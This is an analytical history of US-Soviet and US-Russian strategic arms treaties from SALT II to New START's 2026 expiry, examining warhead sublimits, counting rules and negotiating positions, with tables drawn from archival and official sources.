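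In his *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986), Reagan gave Soviet violations as the reason for going ahead. The main charge concerned the SS-25, a mobile missile with one warhead. The treaty allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and Washington said the SS-25 was the Soviets' second. Moscow replied that it was a modernised SS-13 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, 1985). Podvig describes the SS-25 as a separate programme that began in 1977, which favours the American reading. Under the treaty, however, whether a missile counted as new depended on how far it differed from existing types in size, stages and fuel.

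Washington also accused Moscow of encrypting the data its missiles transmitted during test flights and of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Of all these charges, only the dispute over the total concerned the number of weapons. In his memorandum, Poindexter acknowledged that the Soviets were still dismantling MIRVed weapons under the agreed procedures to make room for new ones.

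Shortly before the breach, officials were still considering whether to dismantle another submarine. Poindexter had earlier advised Reagan to wait until near the end of the year, because delay had no significant military drawback and an early breach could disrupt a summit, the defence budget and the November elections. Reagan's advisers then agreed unanimously to deploy the bomber and overhaul the submarines.

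The B-52 landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas on 28 November 1986. It carried no cruise missiles but counted toward the limit because it was equipped to carry 12. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported protests from Britain, West Germany, Canada and the Netherlands. Senator Sam Nunn, usually an ally of the Pentagon, said the decision helped the Soviet Union because the Soviets could produce missiles faster. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called the decision a "major mistake".

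Reagan replaced the treaty's numbers with a promise that the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or more ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, assuming the threat did not change significantly. An interagency study that autumn, sent to Poindexter in *Memorandum From Sven Kraemer and Robert Linhard*, favored this approach on the grounds that the sublimits were obsolete and permitted a continued Soviet build-up. The new policy had two totals and no nested sublimits. Neither total was a fixed number, because each depended on what the Soviet Union deployed.

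### Soviet forces at the limits

By 1985 the Soviet Union had dismantled many more weapons than the United States. At the June meeting, Reagan put the totals at 755 and 294 and asked his advisers how to answer critics who cited them. Vessey explained that the United States had put MIRVs on its missiles first, so the Soviets had been removing much older, single-warhead weapons. An aide to Senator Dale Bumpers later gave figures of more than 500 and 48, perhaps counting from a later date. The number of weapons dismantled is a poor measure of how much each side gave up when the replacements carry more warheads.

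The composition of the Soviet force is more informative. Podvig's archival figures give these totals, with the number of warheads calculated from them.

| Soviet ICBMs | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ICBMs | 1,398 | 1,398 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Heavy missiles | 308 | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Types that counted as MIRVed | 818 | 818 | 810 | 744 |
| Warheads, approximately | 6,450 | 6,450 | 6,500 | 6,450 |

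The number of Soviet MIRVed ICBMs rose from 608 in 1979 to 818, two below the limit. The total number of ICBM launchers stayed at the 1,398 declared in 1979 even as the Soviet Union added mobile missiles, so each new launcher replaced an old one. Reagan said in May 1986 that the Soviet Union was also within a few launchers of the limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles. The Soviet force grew to just under several limits and stayed there, which suggests that the limits were restraining it.

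But Soviet planners had already wanted about this many warheads. Podvig found that in the late 1960s and early 1970s they aimed for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and meant to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. He thinks internal factors may have limited the programme more than treaties did. Gromyko may have settled on 820 in 1977 because it fitted the force Moscow already intended to build. No record shows what either government would have built without the limits, so it is impossible to tell from the Soviet numbers how much was due to the treaty rather than the plan.

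American intelligence tried to estimate the difference. The National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in a No-SALT Environment* (1986) started from about 10,000 Soviet strategic warheads and bombs in service.

| Projected Soviet warheads and bombs | Within the SALT II sublimits | Without SALT limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 12,000 | 12,000 to 14,000 |
| 1996 | 14,000 to 15,000 | 16,000 to 20,000, with a deliberate effort to expand |

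Both sides of the American debate could use these projections. Bumpers cited the several thousand extra warheads expected by the mid-1990s, while Reagan's officials could point out that warhead numbers would grow by nearly half even under the limits.

The analysts expected that if Moscow chose to expand its forces, it would keep older MIRVed missiles as new ones arrived and exceed the sublimits in 1987 or 1988. Instead, Moscow removed SS-17s and SS-19s as it deployed the new ten-warhead SS-24, and the number of MIRVed ICBMs fell. The analysts had been told to assume that Moscow saw little chance of a new agreement, but the two governments were negotiating one.

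## START and the argument over who may mix, 1982 to 1991

The negotiations produced START I, which limited warheads as well as delivery vehicles. Under SALT II, a government that replaced a single-warhead missile with a ten-warhead one gained nine warheads without using any more of its 2,250 permitted delivery vehicles. Richard Burt, the chief American negotiator under President George H. W. Bush, said in December 1989 that Soviet offensive nuclear weapons had quadrupled since the early 1970s and American ones had doubled, and that the SALT agreements had allowed the build-up. The Washington Post's *START Treaty Will impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (1990) quoted him the following spring.

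### Counting warheads

The SALT agreements had relied on satellites, which could not show what was inside a missile, but by 1987 Moscow was willing to admit inspectors. At a meeting that December, recorded by the Office of the Historian, Admiral John Howe suggested that a Soviet inspector could choose any missile tube on an American submarine. The Navy would then remove the missile and show that it carried no more warheads than the United States had declared.

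START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads: ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19, three for the Minuteman III and one for the SS-25. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an official American commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that a "warhead" in the treaty is a unit of account, not a physical object. Ten SS-25s therefore used as much of the warhead limit as one SS-18. This gave Moscow a reason to prefer small missiles that it had not had under SALT II.

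Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, worried that the United States could test a missile with 12 or 14 warheads, declare it as carrying ten, and quickly add the others in a crisis. The treaty dealt with this by banning flight tests with more warheads than the declared number.

A new type of missile counted for at least as many warheads as it had carried in a test. NTI's *START I Treaty* also gives a minimum count for most new types, equal to 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. A new missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and 300-kilogram warheads would count as carrying five warheads, even if it had flown with only two.

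### Reagan's opening proposal

The American delegation made its first START proposal in Geneva on 29 June 1982. FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology* gives the main limits for each side:

- 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, of which no more than 2,500 could be on ICBMs
- 850 deployed ballistic missiles, of which no more than 110 could be heavy ICBMs

Bombers would wait for a second phase, when Washington would accept an equal ceiling on them.

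The limit of 5,000 would have affected both countries about equally. The United States would have had to give up 43 percent of its missile warheads and the Soviet Union 39 percent, according to the Congressional Budget Office's projections for the mid-1980s. But the two sublimits would have constrained almost only the Soviet Union. American ICBMs would carry about 2,150 warheads, so the United States could have added 350 more under the ICBM sublimit, and it had no modern heavy missiles to scrap.

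An American paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XI, START I* calculated that the proposal would require the Soviet Union to cut its ICBM warheads by 58 percent and its heavy ICBMs by 65 percent. It warned that special limits on heavy missiles could look like an arbitrary attack on the structure of Soviet forces. That description was fair, because Moscow would have had to dismantle most of its land-based force and, to use its full allowance of 5,000 warheads, put at least 2,500 at sea, about 1,000 more than projected.

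The Soviet delegation left the talks in December 1983 and returned in 1985. That September, Moscow proposed a limit of 6,000 "nuclear charges", with no more than 60 percent of them in any one basing mode (land, sea or air). A side could therefore have up to 3,600 on ICBMs or up to 3,600 on submarines. In November the United States asked for a limit of 3,000 on ICBMs but no separate limit on submarine missiles. The two governments were only 600 warheads apart on land-based missiles, but Moscow wanted the same rule to apply to each kind of force.

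Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Reykjavik in October 1986 on 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. The American draft treaty of May 1987 added three sublimits inside the 6,000:

- 4,800 warheads on ballistic missiles
- within those, 3,300 on ICBMs
- within those, 1,650 on heavy ICBMs and any others with more than six warheads

This was a chain like SALT II's, and its two innermost limits applied only to land-based missiles.

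### Nitze and Akhromeyev

On 9 December 1987, the day after Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, a working group met at the State Department to prepare a joint statement on START. Paul Nitze, who had led the opposition to SALT II, headed the American side, and Akhromeyev headed the Soviet side.

Akhromeyev brought a draft with a ceiling of 5,100 ballistic missile warheads and a sublimit of 3,300 on "ICBM and SLBM warheads". Someone had crossed out the "and" and written "or", which made the sublimit apply to each kind of missile separately.

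Nitze said the United States would prefer 4,800 over 5,100, but he objected mainly to the lower limit. He wanted to delete the words "or SLBM warheads" from it so that it would apply only to ICBMs and, as he put it, "there would be freedom to mix".

Akhromeyev suggested deleting the whole clause instead, leaving only the ceiling on ballistic missile warheads. Nitze asked why they could not keep the part about ICBMs, since it would limit both countries. Akhromeyev checked that the Americans wanted no sublimit on submarine missiles. Nitze confirmed this and added that the warheads on those missiles would still count toward the 4,800.

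Akhromeyev said the disagreement was about the rights of the two sides, not about substance. The Soviet Union would not exceed 3,300 ICBM warheads in any event, and it had already accepted 1,540 warheads on 154 heavy missiles to meet American concerns. But he asked why Moscow should accept the sublimits Washington proposed if Washington would not accept one on its submarine missiles.

Nitze replied that there was no inequality, because the 3,300 limit would also apply to the United States. Ronald Lehman, another American negotiator, added that if the Soviet Union did not intend to exceed that number, it should have no difficulty agreeing to it. He said that both SALT agreements had used sublimits within a total.

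Kenneth Adelman, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked Akhromeyev to explain his position. Akhromeyev acknowledged that the Americans might be right in formal legal terms, since the ceilings applied to both countries. But he said that in practice a limit on ICBMs without one on SLBMs would be a Soviet concession, because the two sides had built different forces. Nitze answered that the treaty would require many changes in American forces too, and that neither side would keep everything it had started with. Akhromeyev agreed that this was true for both sides, and they moved on to cruise missiles.

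### Testing the two arguments

The table applies each proposal to a force with 4,900 ballistic missile warheads, the ceiling the two governments agreed to the next day.

| Sublimit inside the 4,900 | ICBM warheads | SLBM warheads |
|---|---|---|
| None, as Akhromeyev suggested | 0 to 4,900 | 0 to 4,900 |
| 3,300 on ICBMs only, as Nitze wanted | 0 to 3,300 | 1,600 to 4,900 |
| 3,300 on each, as in the Soviet draft | 1,600 to 3,300 | 1,600 to 3,300 |

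Nitze's version allowed more freedom to mix than the Soviet draft but less than Akhromeyev's alternative. A country could have put all its missile warheads at sea but not all of them on land.

Akhromeyev was right about the practical effect. Soviet ICBMs carried about 6,500 warheads in the late 1980s, so a sublimit of 3,300 would have required the Soviet Union to remove about half. The United States, with about 2,150 by the earlier projection, could have added more than 1,000. Nitze replied that American forces would also have to change, which was true under the treaty's overall limits, but Akhromeyev was objecting to the ICBM sublimit.

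But Akhromeyev had also weakened his case by saying that the Soviet Union would not exceed 3,300. Both governments had already agreed in principle to cut their forces by 50 percent, and half of 6,500 is 3,250. The sublimit would have taken away only the right to move back toward land-based missiles later. Brezhnev had defended a similar right in 1974, when he refused to limit MIRVs on heavy missiles.

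A matching limit on SLBM warheads would also have had little effect on the United States, so the right it was protecting had about the same practical value as the one it asked the Soviet Union to give up. The Navy eventually built 18 Trident submarines, each with 24 missile tubes. At eight warheads per missile, they could carry 3,456 warheads, so a limit of 3,300 would have meant giving up one submarine or removing some warheads.

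Lehman's precedent was sound, because SALT II limited MIRVed ICBMs to 820 and set no separate limit on MIRVed SLBMs. But Gromyko accepted the 820 limit in 1977 in return for an American promise not to limit MIRVs on heavy missiles. Ten years later, Moscow had already agreed to halve its heavy missiles, and Washington was asking for a limit on ICBMs as well.

The best argument for treating ICBMs differently was that they were fast, accurate and vulnerable, so they gave both sides a reason to fire first. Soviet negotiators did not accept this distinction. At a later meeting, Alexei Obukhov said it was unjustifiable to divide strategic weapons into types and call some less destabilising than others. The American argument was also getting weaker, because the new Trident II missile was accurate enough to threaten silos from the sea.

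### How 4,900 survived and 3,300 did not

When the working group met again that night, Nitze asked whether the Soviets were ready to agree on a number between 4,800 and 5,100. Akhromeyev said they were not. Nitze raised the 3,300 limit again. According to the Office of the Historian, Akhromeyev said the Americans could return to that limit in future talks, but the current text covered only the combined total for ICBMs and SLBMs.

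The two men were still negotiating the next day while Reagan and Gorbachev met at the White House, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The joint statement published by the Reagan Library (1987) set the ceiling at 4,900, which was 100 above the American proposal and 200 below the Soviet one. This left at least 1,100 of the 6,000 permitted warheads for bombers, compared with 1,200 under the American proposal and 900 under the Soviet one.

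In January 1988 Reagan's instructions to his negotiators still called for a sublimit on ICBM warheads, preferably 3,000 and at most 3,300. A document from the Reagan Library shows that they also dropped the American limit of 1,650 and accepted the Soviet figure of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles.

When Nitze met Obukhov in Washington in March, the ICBM limit was the only warhead sublimit the Americans were still seeking. Nitze said the limit mattered for Senate ratification, and that he would consider another way of recording Akhromeyev's assurance. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Obukhov offered two alternatives. One would limit ICBMs or SLBMs to 3,300 and bomber weapons to 1,100. The other would let each government decide its own ratio of ICBM to SLBM warheads.

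The first offer would have removed much of the freedom to mix by limiting missile warheads to 4,900 and bomber weapons to 1,100. Together these limits equaled the overall ceiling of 6,000, so neither country could have exchanged missile warheads for bomber weapons, an option especially useful to the United States. The second offer was freedom to mix, this time from Moscow. Obukhov was willing to drop the 1,100 limit if the Americans accepted strict rules for counting cruise missiles.

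The new Bush administration reviewed the question in June 1989. In *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, which has a paper on the options attached, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, approved the recommendation to let the American negotiator show flexibility on the ICBM sublimit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department favoured this, but the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed it, at least for the time being. Opponents thought additional Soviet ICBM warheads would increase the danger of a first strike.

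Scowcroft's staff considered the sublimit a minor constraint compared with the limits of 4,900 and 1,540 and the planned cut in Soviet throw-weight. They did not think it was worth what Moscow would demand in return. The final treaty had no overall limit on ICBM warheads.

This judgement depended partly on trusting Soviet plans. Without the sublimit, Moscow could legally put all 4,900 missile warheads on land-based missiles, 1,600 more than Washington had wanted to allow. But Akhromeyev had said openly that Moscow did not intend to go above 3,300, and the other limits covered the weapons that American officials feared most.

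### The limits in START I

Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Each side had seven years from its entry into force to meet these limits:

- 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles, including no more than 154 heavy ICBMs
- 6,000 counted warheads
- within the 6,000, no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles
- within the 4,900, no more than 1,540 on heavy ICBMs
- also within the 4,900, no more than 1,100 on mobile ICBMs

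A separate limit kept the total throw-weight of each side's missiles to 3,600 metric tons.

Let H be the number of counted warheads on heavy ICBMs, M the number on mobile ICBMs, R the number on all other ballistic missiles and B the number on bombers. The warhead limits are then:

- H ≤ 1,540
- M ≤ 1,100
- H + M + R ≤ 4,900
- H + M + R + B ≤ 6,000

Under START I, no warhead could count toward both the limit for heavy ICBMs and the limit for mobile ICBMs. The Bush Library's *Soviet United States Joint Statement Treaty* records that the two governments had agreed to ban mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs. SALT II's sublimits, by contrast, were nested, so every MIRVed ICBM also counted toward the two wider sublimits.

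American officials had considered a chain here too. One option in Scowcroft's paper was a combined limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy and mobile ICBMs, with a sublimit on those carried by mobile ICBMs. The paper gave several possible sublimits, from 500 to 1,000, and the table uses 800.

| Warheads kept on heavy ICBMs | Mobile warheads allowed by START I | Mobile warheads allowed by the chain |
|---|---|---|
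| 1,540 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 1,040 | 1,100 | 500 |
| 740 | 1,100 | 800 |
| 0 | 1,100 | 800 |

The chain would have made Moscow choose between its two most worrying kinds of ICBM. For each SS-18 it scrapped, it could have deployed ten single-warhead SS-25s, up to a total of 800. Some American officials objected that this treated the two weapons as equivalent. The SS-18 was the missile they most feared, while a mobile missile was hard to find, so its owner had less reason to fire it early. Parallel limits avoided that comparison but did not let Moscow deploy more mobile missiles in return for scrapping more SS-18s.

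The United States had first wanted to ban mobile ICBMs, partly because limits on them were hard to verify. The Soviet Union proposed a limit of 1,600 warheads on them, and most of the figures that American officials considered in 1989 were between 500 and 1,000. The two sides settled on 1,100 in 1990. Both countries were below this number when they signed the treaty, so it limited growth without requiring any cuts. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* points out that the limit applied in practice only to the Soviet Union after the United States decided not to deploy mobile ICBMs. The limit on heavy missiles also applied in practice only to the Soviet Union, because the United States had none and the treaty banned new types.

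The wider limits required large cuts from both countries. The holdings here are from September 1990, counted by the treaty's rules.

| | Limit | United States | US cut | Soviet Union | Soviet cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 2,246 | 29% | 2,500 | 36% |
| All counted warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 43% | 10,271 | 42% |
| Ballistic missile warheads | 4,900 | 8,210 | 40% | 9,416 | 48% |
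| Heavy ICBM warheads | 1,540 | 0 | none | 3,080 | 50% |

Both countries began below every SALT II sublimit and could keep adding warheads, but START I's main ceilings left neither any room for increases.

The heavy-missile limit also led to a dispute about rights that Moscow might never use. Yuri Nazarkin, the chief Soviet negotiator from 1989, recalls in his memoir *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) that Moscow wanted permission to build new silos to replace any of the remaining 154 that it eliminated. When Burt asked why, Nazarkin mentioned earthquakes and "internal political processes". Burt asked whether he meant Kazakhstan, where there were 104 SS-18s, and Nazarkin nodded. The treaty allowed replacement silos in exceptional cases. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union broke up and Kazakhstan became independent.

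START's totals left out sea-launched cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. Akhromeyev had said in 1987 that there could be no treaty without limits on sea-launched cruise missiles, in which the United States had the advantage. Moscow wanted a limit of 400 but eventually accepted annual declarations outside the treaty, with neither side planning to deploy more than 880 nuclear-armed missiles of this type. The Soviet Union also promised, in a separate declaration, to have no more than 500 Backfires.

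### Bombers at a discount

At Reykjavik, the two sides agreed that a bomber carrying only bombs and short-range missiles would count as one delivery vehicle and one warhead, however many weapons it carried. Nazarkin calls this the biggest Soviet concession in the negotiations, because the United States had the stronger bomber force.

American officials insisted on a discount for long-range cruise missiles too. In *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff* (1989), Davis told Scowcroft's deputy that the United States had accepted limits on bomber weapons only on the understanding that they would be "heavily discounted", because otherwise it might not have enough weapons for its war plans. An attached paper added that a central American goal was to encourage Moscow to rely more on bombers, which were too slow for a surprise attack. Inspectors would also have found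 it very hard to check each aircraft's load, which could change quickly.

In December 1987 the Americans proposed counting six cruise missiles for every bomber equipped to carry them, even though some could carry 20. By March 1988 they had raised the number to ten. The Soviet negotiator Obukhov wanted to count the maximum load, which he put at 28 for a B-52 and 22 for a B-1. The 1,100 warhead places that ballistic missiles could not fill would have been enough for 183 B-52s at six each, 110 at ten or 39 at 28.

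Under the final rule, each of the first 150 American cruise-missile bombers counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 Soviet cruise-missile bombers counted as eight but could carry up to 16, according to FAS's *START* (1991). Any additional cruise-missile bomber counted as the full number of warheads it was equipped to carry.

An earlier version, from May 1990, had covered 210 Soviet bombers carrying no more than 12 cruise missiles each. The later change raised the Soviet allowance of uncounted cruise missiles from 840 to 1,440, close to the American figure of 1,500.

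The table compares three American forces that each count as exactly 6,000 warheads. Each cruise-missile bomber carries 20 missiles, and every other bomber is assumed to carry 12 bombs.

| Missile warheads | Cruise-missile bombers | Bombers with bombs only | Counted warheads | Weapons carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | 110 | 0 | 6,000 | 7,100 |
| 4,500 | 150 | 0 | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| 4,400 | 150 | 100 | 6,000 | 8,600 |

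Replacing 400 missile warheads with 40 cruise-missile bombers adds 400 weapons to the force. Replacing another 100 warheads with bombers that carry only bombs adds 1,100 more. The counting rule gave governments an incentive to make both changes, though no sublimit required either. The limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles restricted how far they could take these substitutions, since every bomber counted toward it.

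Moscow had the same kind of discount but less opportunity to use it. Soviet bombers had to fly from Soviet territory to the United States and back, while American ones could use bases closer to their targets. Nazarkin writes that each additional cruise missile cut a bomber's range by about 700 kilometres. Akhromeyev had told Nitze that older Soviet bombers might carry only six cruise missiles. The rule would have counted a bomber with that load as carrying eight, two more than it actually had.

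But some American officials worried that the discount would eventually favour the Soviet Union, which had much stronger air defences. In June 1989 Bush kept the rule of ten per bomber, partly as a hedge against delays to the new B-2. The discount also made START I's reductions look larger than they were. Each country had to cut its counted warheads by more than 40 percent, but the FAS chronology puts the actual reduction in strategic warheads at 25 to 35 percent.

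## From START II to the end of New START, 1993 to 2026

In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union broke up, Bush proposed a ban on all MIRVed ICBMs and offered to cut the warheads on American Trident submarines by a third. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) recounts that Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, accepted the ban in principle but considered the package unfair because it would fall mainly on Russia's land-based missiles and leave the United States ahead in bombers and submarine missiles.

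Akhromeyev had made much the same complaint to Nitze in 1987, but this time the United States agreed to a sublimit on its submarine missile warheads. Its 18 Trident submarines could carry 3,456 warheads. A one-third cut would have left about 2,300, but the final limit was lower, at 1,750.

### Sublimits of zero

Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in Moscow on 3 January 1993. The *START II Treaty* set these limits for each side, in two phases:

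| Most warheads allowed | By December 2001 | By January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| All deployed warheads | 4,250 | 3,500 |
| SLBM warheads | 2,160 | 1,750 |
| Warheads on MIRVed ICBMs | 1,200 | 0 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 650 | 0 |

In START II's first phase, the limit for heavy ICBMs was nested within the limit for MIRVed ICBMs, and submarine-launched missiles had a separate limit. In the second phase, each side could have only single-warhead missiles on land. The treaty also ended START I's discount for bombers by counting each bomber as the number of weapons it was actually equipped to carry.

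In the last weeks of 1992, the United States made two concessions to save Russia money. Russia could keep 105 of its 170 SS-19s with one warhead each instead of six. It could also reuse 90 of the 154 silos that held SS-18s, as long as the new missiles carried only one warhead each. Moscow promised in exchange to scrap all of its SS-18s. START II limited missile canisters in the converted silos to a width of 2.5 metres, to keep out new heavy missiles.

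The Senate committee printed estimates of what the treaty would do to the two forces.

| | US, December 1994 | US under START II | Russia, December 1994 | Russia under START II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM warheads | 2,499 | 500 | 6,078 | 805 |
| SLBM warheads | 3,648 | 1,680 | 2,560 | 1,712 |
| Bomber weapons | 4,884 | 1,260 | 1,784 | 744 |
| Total | 11,031 | 3,440 | 10,422 | 3,261 |

Both warhead totals would have fallen by more than two-thirds. The share on submarines would have grown to about half in each country, with the sharper increase in Russia. ICBMs carried 58 percent of Russian warheads in 1994 and would have carried 25 percent under the treaty. The American share on ICBMs would have fallen from 23 to 15 percent, while the share on submarines rose from 33 to 49 percent.

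That mix was expensive for Russia, which had little money. Replacing one SS-18's ten warheads on land would have taken ten new missiles and ten launchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011) estimates that Russia would have needed more than 800 ICBMs, 13 submarines and 78 bombers to reach even 3,000 warheads. About 700 of those ICBMs would have been purpose-built single-warhead missiles. In July 2009 Russia had 241 of these and was adding fewer than ten a year.

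START II also left the United States better placed than Russia to reverse its cuts. Both sides could meet the limits partly by taking warheads off missiles and storing them. Russia could in theory have put 525 warheads back on its 105 SS-19s. The United States could have put back about 2,000, by returning 500 Minuteman IIIs from one warhead to three and 336 Trident missiles from five to eight.

### Why START II never took effect

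The US Senate approved START II in 1996. In 2000 the Russian parliament made the treaty's entry into force depend on American ratification of missile defence agreements that the two governments had reached in 1997. The United States did not ratify them and then withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia abandoned START II on 14 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)*.

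Each government blamed the other. In a letter to the president, published in the White House's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote that Russia had attached unacceptable conditions. Russia said that the treaty had lapsed with the limits on missile defence. Moscow had a reason to connect the two, since a country that gives up its MIRVed missiles has fewer warheads with which to overwhelm a defence. It also stood to gain from escaping the ban, because MIRVs were its cheapest way to keep up with the American total.

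### One number and no rules for counting it

By then George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty of 24 May 2002. It required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads on 31 December 2012. Its first article, as published in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, let each side decide the composition and structure of its own forces.

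After trying for more than 30 years to reshape the Soviet force, Washington now gave up. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he saw no reason to dictate the composition of Russia's forces by law. Bush wrote that there was "no longer the need to narrowly regulate every step" the two countries took.

There was also the practical reason that the Pentagon wanted to keep most of its missiles, submarines and bombers and meet the limit by removing warheads, which it could later put back. Under START I's counting rules, the planned American force would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads. Russia wanted those rules and wanted both sides to destroy the launchers and warheads they retired. It gave way in May, apparently because it could get no other limit on American forces. In exchange it got a legally binding treaty, which the Pentagon had opposed, and could keep its MIRVed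 ICBMs.

The treaty did not define a strategic warhead. The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia did not count bomber weapons at all. The treaty's only limit, 2,200 warheads, was to apply on the day the treaty expired, so either side could have exceeded it at any time before then. New START replaced the treaty on 5 February 2011, almost two years before the limit would have applied.

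### New START's three totals

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) lists three limits for each side, to be met by February 2018:

- 800 delivery vehicles, whether deployed or not
- within the 800, no more than 700 deployed
- 1,550 deployed warheads

The limit of 700 is nested inside the limit of 800, but it distinguishes launchers by whether they contain missiles rather than by weapon type. The composition clause in Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* gives each party "the right to determine for itself the composition and structure" of its strategic arms. SALT II had used similar words, but each party could choose only within that treaty's sublimits.

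Each government had its own reasons to accept this. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) describes the freedom to return stored warheads to missiles as useful if a warhead type failed or relations with Russia collapsed. American officials also worried less than before about a surprise attack on their silos.

Russia kept few submarines at sea and relied on mobile ICBMs to survive an attack. START I had capped the warheads on those missiles at 1,100, and New START removed the cap. Russia could also put several warheads on each new ICBM, which suited it because it could build only a few of them a year. Full freedom to mix therefore let the United States keep spare room on its missiles and bombers and let Russia keep MIRVed and mobile missiles on land, which was what each government most wanted to protect.

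### One bomber, one warhead

New START counted the actual number of warheads on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so inspectors would have found the bombers empty, and the negotiators had to agree on a number.

Under the rule, bombers used up very little of the warhead limit. Five B-52s with 20 cruise missiles each would have counted as 100 warheads under START II, while New START counted 100 such bombers, carrying 2,000 missiles, as 100 warheads.

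The limit of 700 restrained this because a bomber counted the same as a missile toward it. The table assumes that a government fills both limits and equips each bomber for 16 weapons.

| Bombers | Missiles | Missile warheads | Average per missile | Weapons the force could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 1,550 | 2.2 | 1,550 |
| 60 | 640 | 1,490 | 2.3 | 2,450 |
| 100 | 600 | 1,450 | 2.4 | 3,050 |
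| 200 | 500 | 1,350 | 2.7 | 4,550 |

Replacing a single-warhead missile with a bomber left both counts unchanged and added 15 weapons. On paper, the single-warhead ICBM, which START II would have made the only kind of ICBM, was the worst use of a place under the delivery vehicle limit. The rule also slightly encouraged MIRVs, because a government with more bombers had room for fewer missiles and had to put more warheads on each one to use its full allowance.

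Obama's officials defended the discount as Reagan's had, arguing that bombers take hours to arrive and their crews can turn back. Cost was probably a stronger restraint than either limit, since a new bomber is very expensive but takes up little of a treaty total.

### The objection and the reply

The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010) objected that the treaty did not limit MIRVs, throw-weight or heavy missiles, so Russia's entire missile force could consist of heavy MIRVed missiles. Russia had already announced a new heavy ICBM. The paper argued that the lack of limits was hard to reconcile with the policy of the US administration, which called such missiles destabilising and was reducing every American ICBM to one warhead.

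They also disputed the official claim in the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010) that the warhead limit was 30 percent lower than the Moscow Treaty's. They cited a Russian news agency's report that Russia could keep 2,100 warheads under the new rules. That figure is plausible because Russia had 76 bombers, and if each carried eight weapons, a Russian force at the treaty limit would have 2,082 warheads.

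Their complaint that only the United States would have to cut its delivery vehicles was weaker. Russia had last declared 809 and the United States 1,198, so the United States would have to make almost all the cuts needed to meet the limit of 800. But the American total included 100 empty silos, 96 tubes on submarines converted to carry cruise missiles, and 47 B-1 bombers that no longer had a nuclear role, about 240 in all.

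Supporters answered the main objection by pointing to the lower totals. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had defended START II in 1995 by arguing that if American ICBMs carried one warhead each, Russia would have to use so much of its force to destroy them that the attack would leave it worse off.

The argument also works for New START, even without a sublimit on Russia. Suppose the United States has 450 single-warhead ICBMs and Russia aims two warheads at each. Russia would use 900 of its 1,550 missile warheads to destroy at most 450. It would have 650 left, while the United States would have about 1,100 on submarines and bombers, even counting each bomber as one warhead. In 1979 the exchange had favoured the attacker, because two warheads could destroy a Minuteman III carrying three.

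But this answers only half of the objection. If Russia put all 1,550 warheads on ten-warhead missiles in silos, the United States could aim two warheads at each of the 155 silos with only 310. Russia would then have a strong reason to fire early in a crisis. Reducing the warheads on American missiles would not weaken that incentive. Russia's mobile missiles do weaken it, but the treaty let Russia decide how many to build.

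The other part of the reply was inspection. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and in ten of them inspectors could pick a missile at random and check whether it carried the declared number of warheads. If a government had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates concluded that Russia could not cheat enough to matter militarily.

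This protection depended on continued cooperation. Inspections stopped in the spring of 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits. Satellites could still count launchers but not warheads, so SALT II's sublimits would have been easier to check without inspectors than New START's warhead total.

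### After 5 February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the one five-year extension it allowed. Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits for a year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that included China.

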